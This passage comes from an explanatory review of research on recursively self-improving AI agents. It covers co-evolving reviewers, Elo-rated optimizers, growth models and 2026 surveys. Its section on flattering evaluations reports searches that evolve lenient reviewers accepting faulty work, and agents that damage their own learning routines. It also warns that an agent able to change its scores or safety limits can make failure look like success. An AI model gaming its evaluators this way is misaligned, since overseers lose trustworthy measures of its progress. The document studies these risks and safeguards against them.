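| Proof writing, later agent | Average score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 21.5 million, 88.0 million |

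Paper writing shows the clearest gain. Four AI reviewers, one of which came from the Red Queen search, judged 100 papers from each writer. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends against reporting results with the judge that guided the search, because agents may have adapted to its biases. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates are 25.7% for HGM-H and 42.0% for the first Red Queen writer, still a large difference. But no human experts read the papers, and the strictest reviewer accepted just 1% and 2%. The later Red Queen writer took about five times as many tokens to find and added only 1.7 points, well within the margin of error.

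The proof results are weaker. The later prover beat a human-designed system by 4.33 to 4.07, but scored slightly lower, 4.03 to 4.08, when Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that had evolved with it. In a separate experiment with a cheaper model, they let the code of provers and graders evolve but used the same grader for scoring throughout. The best prover then averaged 3.05, against 3.60 for the full system. This comparison nearly isolates the benefit of changing the evaluator, but with only 20 problems the margins of error overlap widely.

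On DeepSWE, where real tests check the code, an evolving reviewer also judged it. The Red Queen coder led HGM-H's by two tasks out of 28, but the reviewer may have contributed little to that lead. The search found its best coder after three of the 11 reviewer changes, and every reviewer before the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no guidance. On Polyglot, the Red Queen coder solved three more tasks out of 166 than HGM-H's, though according to the companion post it needed 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

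Evaluation accounted for most of the cost. In the searches that used GPT-5.5, validation took 65% to 69% of the tokens and editing took 18% to 23%. Iacob and colleagues cut the cost by a factor of 13, with little loss of accuracy, by using a cheaper open model for the reviewing agents and keeping GPT-5.5 for the edits. Their co-author Nic Lane calls this "a narrow result" in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*.

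None of these comparisons tests whether later meta agents are better editors. Iacob and colleagues expect gains to compound over a longer series of increasingly strict evaluators, but wrote in July 2026 that this is "exactly what we have not yet run at scale". In the paper's October version, they still say only that they believe progress over longer searches is possible.

### Escher-Loop: rating optimizers by competition

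*Escher-Loop* (2026) keeps the task's scoring function fixed but changes how the search evaluates its improvers. It evolves a population of "task agents", which are programs that try to solve a mathematical problem, and a population of "optimizer agents", which write new task agents based on earlier ones and their scores. Optimizers also rewrite optimizers, so the source of variation evolves too.

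To compare two optimizers, the system gives them the same sample of task agents to improve. The optimizer that produces the better task agent wins, and the system adjusts both ratings with the Elo formula from chess:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent and lower against a higher-rated one. Every optimizer starts at 1,200, so the winner of a first match rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. Beating an opponent rated 200 points higher earns about 24 points. The search has to score the new task agents anyway, so the ratings need no extra tests.

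Each match resembles a small swap test, because both optimizers start from the same material. The benchmark gets harder as the task agents and the rival optimizers improve. But an Elo rating only compares an optimizer with its recent opponents, so an optimizer rated 1,400 late in the run may be much better than one rated 1,400 early on, or no better.

*Escher-Loop* compares the full system with several simpler versions, each with the same budget of 10 million tokens per problem, counting an input token as a quarter of an output token. One problem is to fit as many points as possible into an 11-dimensional arrangement (the kissing number problem), and another is to pack 26 circles into a square. A score of 1 matches a reference result used with AlphaEvolve:

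| Optimizers | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Best evolved optimizer, then frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Fixed pool of 50 optimizers | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Evolving, with all ratings held at 1,200 | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Evolving, with random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

The frozen evolved optimizer beat the handwritten one on both problems, which is good evidence that the search had found a better improver. Continuing to evolve the optimizers added another 0.038 on the kissing number and 0.014 on circle packing. Selection was essential on the kissing number, where optimizers that kept rewriting one another without meaningful ratings did only about as well as the handwritten one.

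The fixed pool slightly beat the full system on circle packing, so continued self-refinement did not help on every problem. All scores on that problem were between 0.961 and 0.988, which left little room to tell the methods apart. On the project page, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe their results as evidence at matched budgets and make no claim about the highest performance either method could reach.

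*Escher-Loop* measures its runs in tokens and does not report the quality of the optimizers round by round, so its results don't show for how many rounds self-refinement kept producing better optimizers, or whether the gains grew or shrank. Some evolved optimizers detected plateaus and switched from small refinements to larger changes. This could help at any stage of a search, but *Escher-Loop* leaves transfer to other kinds of problem for future work.

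### The risk of flattering evaluations

A search that influences its own evaluation could drift toward easy or flattering tests. If writers and reviewers evolve together, the quickest way to raise the writers' scores is to evolve a reviewer that accepts everything. The scores would then rise without any achievement behind them, as with EURISKO's H59.

In *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this risk by evolving an agent's skills together with the metric that scores them. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), when Zhang's team removed the anchors, a metric for written reports passed almost every case. A separate score for the agent's skills improved at the same time, so the agent's real progress could have hidden the metric's failure.

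The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against this by choosing reviewers for their accuracy on the anchor, regardless of how they treat the system's own writers. Half the papers in the anchor are rejections, so a reviewer that accepts everything is right only 50% of the time. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains why such a fixed set is useful. The items and their human labels never change, so any change in how a judge scores them must come from the judge.

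In the paper-writing experiments, reviewers that the system could replace reached 91% to 95% accuracy on the anchor, compared with 78% for the fixed reviewer. This is evidence against drift on human-written papers, but it doesn't establish that the reviewers judge the agents' own work correctly. The lenient DeepSWE reviewers were also selected by their performance on an anchor, and they still accepted most of the faulty patches that the search produced.

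Iacob and colleagues partly address this gap with an additional safeguard. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI-written papers that the old one accepted, and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them:

score = ½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of collected AI papers rejected

The first two terms use the human-written papers in the anchor. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5, so neither extreme is rewarded. The HGM-H reviewer had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The reviewer that evolved under the new score accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI papers, but similar rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for HGM-H's. The score also treats every collected AI paper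 as one that deserved rejection, so it could penalize a reviewer for recognizing a good one.

The anchor can also be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that in one commercial system a single incorrect label led an optimizer to delete correct compliance rules. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their human labels are imperfect, and that even a good anchor limits evaluators to the distinctions it already contains. Because the anchor never changes, it is a fixed test for evaluators and can saturate like any other fixed test.

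*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also recommends saving earlier versions of the agents and scoring them with both the old and new evaluators. If an unchanged agent gets a higher score from the new evaluator, the evaluator has become more lenient. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its earlier agents, so its developers could run this check on papers and proofs as well as on the anchor.

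Escher-Loop has a simpler defense, because ordinary code checks that each solution is valid and scores it. An optimizer can win a match only by producing a task agent that scores higher on this fixed measure. This rules out flattering judges, but it works only for problems with an exact scoring function. The original ceiling also remains, since matches between optimizers become uninformative once their task agents all score nearly the same.

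## Why gains might compound, and what holds them back

A search can have a good evaluator and still gain less in every round. The case for compounding returns rests on four premises:

1. Improving agents is a skill, so some agents do it better than others on the same budget.
2. The skill is in something the search can edit, such as code or a prompt.
3. Selection can find versions that have more of the skill.
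4. Better versions speed up the search for the next ones by more than those become harder to find.

The first three premises imply only that a search can improve its improver. The fourth determines whether the gains grow.

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since that includes designing machines, it could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. But each improvement might be only half as large as the one before, in which case the machines' ability would approach a limit. Good's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that improvements don't shrink this quickly.

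*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns feedback in technological development as a whole and doesn't require a program to rewrite its own code. His machines could differ from their predecessors in any way, including their hardware. A search that edits only the scaffold around a frozen model tests a much narrower version of the argument.

### Evidence for the first three premises

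The first premise, that some improvers are better than others, has direct support. Chen and colleagues list four studies in which researchers claimed a better improver and ran a swap test with a matched budget. The later improver won in three of them. The fourth was STOP, whose evolved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Researchers may be less likely to publish failures, but STOP's gains on five unfamiliar tasks are hard to explain if all improvers are equally good.

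The second premise is only partly true. Some of the skill is in the scaffold's search strategies and editing tools. Much of the rest, such as the ability to work out why an agent failed, is in the model's weights, which these searches cannot edit.

Selection finds better versions, as the third premise requires, but it also keeps some that only look better. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of a system called Athanor retested 23 of its best candidates, and 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones. The developers of another system, RRSI, ran a scaffold search without their safeguards against overfitting. The resulting scaffold scored 92.8 on the search's own tasks, the highest of any version, but its average on unfamiliar tasks was within a point of the original scaffold's. Saturated tests, where scores are already close to the maximum, add to the problem.

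### A growth equation for the fourth premise

Let qₜ be the quality of the improver at the start of round t, such as the number of useful changes it finds per thousand dollars when it works on a fixed starting agent. A simple equation for the next gain is:

qₜ₊₁ − qₜ = c · qₜ^a / qₜ^b = c · qₜ^(a − b)

The exponent a describes how much a better improver speeds up the search, and b describes how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If a is 1, an improver that is twice as good does twice as much useful work in a round. If b is 2, each further unit of quality takes four times as much work once quality has doubled. The constant c depends on the budget.

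If a is larger than b, each gain is bigger than the last, as the fourth premise requires. If a is smaller than b, the gains shrink towards zero and the search stalls. If the two are equal, every round adds the same amount, c, so the gains neither grow nor shrink. The table shows one case on each side of this threshold, with c and the starting quality both set to 1:

| Case | a | b | Gains in rounds 1 to 4 | Quality after round 4 |
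|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00, 1.41, 1.85, 2.29 | 7.56 |
| Stalling | 1 | 2 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.40, 0.34 | 3.24 |

In the second case the improver never stops getting better, but the hundredth round adds only about 0.07.

The equation assumes the same budget in every round. If the budget in the stalling case doubled each round, the gains would be 1.00, 1.00, 1.33 and 1.85, which looks like compounding even though a and b haven't changed. Ordinary research shows a similar pattern. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Bloom and colleagues that found research effort rising across a range of industries while its productivity fell. Progress can therefore speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work.

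*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a whole in a similar way. Its "recursive gain" corresponds roughly to a, and its "frontier hardness" to b. It also includes the delay before an improvement makes later research more productive, and the possibility that some of the benefit is lost along the way.

Estimating a and b for a self-editing agent would require swap tests over several rounds. Chen and colleagues list two studies that come close. One applied program generators from three successive rounds to the same starting model, and the other applied meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same task agent. In both, later improvers did better, but neither study stated that the budgets were equal. Chen and colleagues did not count how many studies show that the gains themselves grow.

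### The frozen model as a ceiling

The equation has no upper limit, but a frozen model probably imposes one. For any given model and budget, some scaffold makes the best possible improver. If K is the quality of that improver, we can add a factor that shrinks to zero as the search approaches it:

qₜ₊₁ − qₜ = c · qₜ^(a − b) · (1 − qₜ/K)

With the values from the compounding case and K set to 10, gains compound for three rounds (0.90, 1.12 and 1.21), then drop to 1.19 and 1.07 and keep falling as the search stalls. A few rounds of growing gains are therefore weak evidence about what happens later.

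K can be well above what the model achieves on its own. In the Game of 24, for example, the model behind Gödel Agent had to be able to write a search program, but not to solve the puzzles reliably itself.

### Evolved scaffolds and stronger models

If the model sets the ceiling, a newer model might make an evolved scaffold unnecessary. Several of the searches started from a very simple scaffold and used SWE-bench Verified, so we can compare how much evolution added with different models:

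| Search | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| SelfSearch | GPT-5.6 | 75.0% | 76.2% | 5% |
| SelfSearch | DeepSeek V4 | 81.7% | 86.7% | 27% |

The searches in the first and last rows began with much the same scaffold. It solved 20.0% of the tasks with the 2024 model and 81.7% with the 2026 model. Switching to the newer model added about twice as many points as 80 iterations of evolution did with the older one. The two searches used different subsets of the benchmark, and newer models may have seen solutions to these public tasks in training, but neither is likely to explain most of the 62-point difference.

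Evolution added fewer points where the starting score was already high, partly because scores near the benchmark's maximum have less room to improve. The share of failures removed does not decline steadily as starting scores rise. The searches also differed in method and budget, so we can't tell from these figures whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models.

A better test is to keep the scaffold and replace the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting scaffold scored no higher on SWE-bench, while the evolved one gained 9.5 points. This is the best reply to the claim that stronger models make scaffolds obsolete, because the new model's advantage appeared only with the evolved scaffold.

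The reply does not always hold. With either Claude model, the agent evolved on Polyglot did almost no better than its starting scaffold. A scaffold can also hinder a strong model, as Robeyns and colleagues suspected with SICA. Drawing on research on scaffolds, Mingguang Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* that better search methods can substitute for a larger model. They warn that people may therefore wrongly credit a system's gains to the model's ability to improve itself.

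A new model release can raise K and restart progress. But even where a scaffold gets more out of the new model, this growth comes from outside the loop, because the search did not produce the model.

### Loops that also train the model

Some systems remove this limit by changing the model's weights too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes training as the slower but more stable way to make gains last, and scaffold edits as faster and easier to reverse.

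*RSI-Env* (2026) reports a short run in which a system changed both its scaffold and its model. The original system answered 82.0% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. It edited its scaffold and reached 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Each step added 3 points, but the steps were different kinds of change, so we can't conclude much from them about whether the second improver was better than the first. *RSI-Env* also found that gains on the target benchmark could come with losses elsewhere.

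Training does not guarantee steady gains either. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system that revises the training data for a model that reads electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the model's average gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and its scores on three of them fell in the last round.

AI companies run much larger loops of this kind. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes a report in which Anthropic said its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company put the share for September at over 90%. These figures measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much better each model is at improving its successor. In this loop, people also choose research directions, the company can add computing power, and each new model has new weights,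 so even proof that the loop compounds would not show that a search around one frozen model does.

It is also unclear whether such a loop could accelerate without more hardware. Mingguang Chen, Wang and Qu discuss a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data on four leading AI labs from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, research labor can substitute for computing power, so better AI researchers could speed up progress without more of it. In another, which accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs, the two are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

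### Whether the outer loop should change

The outer loop may also limit gains. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that agents must manage their own learning to keep improving themselves. They define metacognitive learning as knowing one's abilities and the available ways to learn, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating how well the plan worked. They call it "extrinsic" if a procedure designed by people controls these steps and "intrinsic" if the agent controls them as it learns.

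They expect a fixed procedure to fail in two situations. The first is when the task changes, since a method that teaches a model to reason may be useless for teaching a robot to move its fingers. The second is when the agent outgrows the procedure. For example, a model's ability to produce answers may improve faster than its ability to check them, and a loop that relies on its checks then becomes less effective.

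Liu and van der Schaar's main example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It chose its own learning tasks and did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But it always learned new skills by the same method, which they suggest could hold it back on harder problems. They acknowledge that a few case studies can't establish their claim and call for systematic comparisons.

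Their argument applies to most of the systems that edit agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the outer loop chooses parents and diagnoses failures, so a better agent does not improve either step. Testing also uses most of the budget in some searches. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine's runs with GPT-5.5, editing took 18% to 23% of the tokens, so even eliminating those tokens would have reduced the total by a factor of at most 1.3. A better editor could help much more by proposing better changes than by working faster. The fixed amount of compute needed for testing lowers *a* in the growth equation.

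The opposite argument is that fixed parts keep the search stable and safe. Without them, a search risks failures like EURISKO's H59 or the Gödel Agent runs that damaged their own learning routine. Mingguang Chen, Wang and Qu argue more generally that a safeguard has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, because anything that can influence the agent could also influence a safeguard running inside it.

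Liu and van der Schaar accept much of this. They warn that an agent with complete control of its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. They prefer to divide the work between people and the agent. For example, people could set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or the agent could gain more control as it proves trustworthy. They also want hard limits on unsafe behavior, and would confine trial-and-error learning to sealed test environments until monitoring is reliable.

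The A-Evolve-Training system trained a language model over four rounds without human help. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on a public leaderboard were not improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. Liu and van der Schaar want agents to make this kind of judgment, but the system could do so only because the leaderboard was outside its control.

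The case for keeping an outer loop fixed is much stronger for some parts than for others. An agent that can change its scores, budget or safety limits can make failure look like success. Letting it change how it picks parents or diagnoses failures is less dangerous, because an independent test can still reveal a bad choice. EvoX, for example, rewrites its search strategy but not how it scores solutions.

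### What the 2026 surveys conclude

Surveys of the field disagree about what should count as success. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) ranks systems on five levels, mainly by what they can do without people. At level 3, a system proposes, tests and installs changes to itself, but its improvement mechanism either stays fixed or is maintained by people. At level 4, it can also rewrite that mechanism and makes sustained progress in a limited domain. Level 5 extends this to a broad range of domains.

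Chen and colleagues point out that being able to rewrite the improvement mechanism does not make it better. *From Grind to Grasp* sets a stricter standard, under which each system must help produce a successor that can make a similar improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue along a series of systems. Gödel Agent can edit everything that level 4 requires, but its searches on the Game of 24 did not meet this standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires the new improver to produce a real gain, because it could otherwise beat the old one just by doing less damage.

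Wen and co-authors judge improvement by whether a system performs tasks better, keeps its earlier abilities, and gets better at making updates. They found better update procedures only in limited settings, and no reliable acceleration. *AI4AI Survey* (2026) examines how far a system can carry an improvement from an idea to a verified result. It finds that AI is increasingly good at planning, coding and running experiments, while people still mostly set the goals and decide what counts as progress. Systems that do well on the separate steps rarely complete the whole process reliably, and evidence for lasting or compounding gains remains limited.

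Mingguang Chen, Wang and Qu classified 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. They expect such loops to converge. Systems with the most reliable evaluators, such as programs that check formal proofs, improve most, and those that rely on a model's opinion of its own work improve least. But the researchers stress that none of the theoretical limits they review rules out large effects from bounded loops that people direct.
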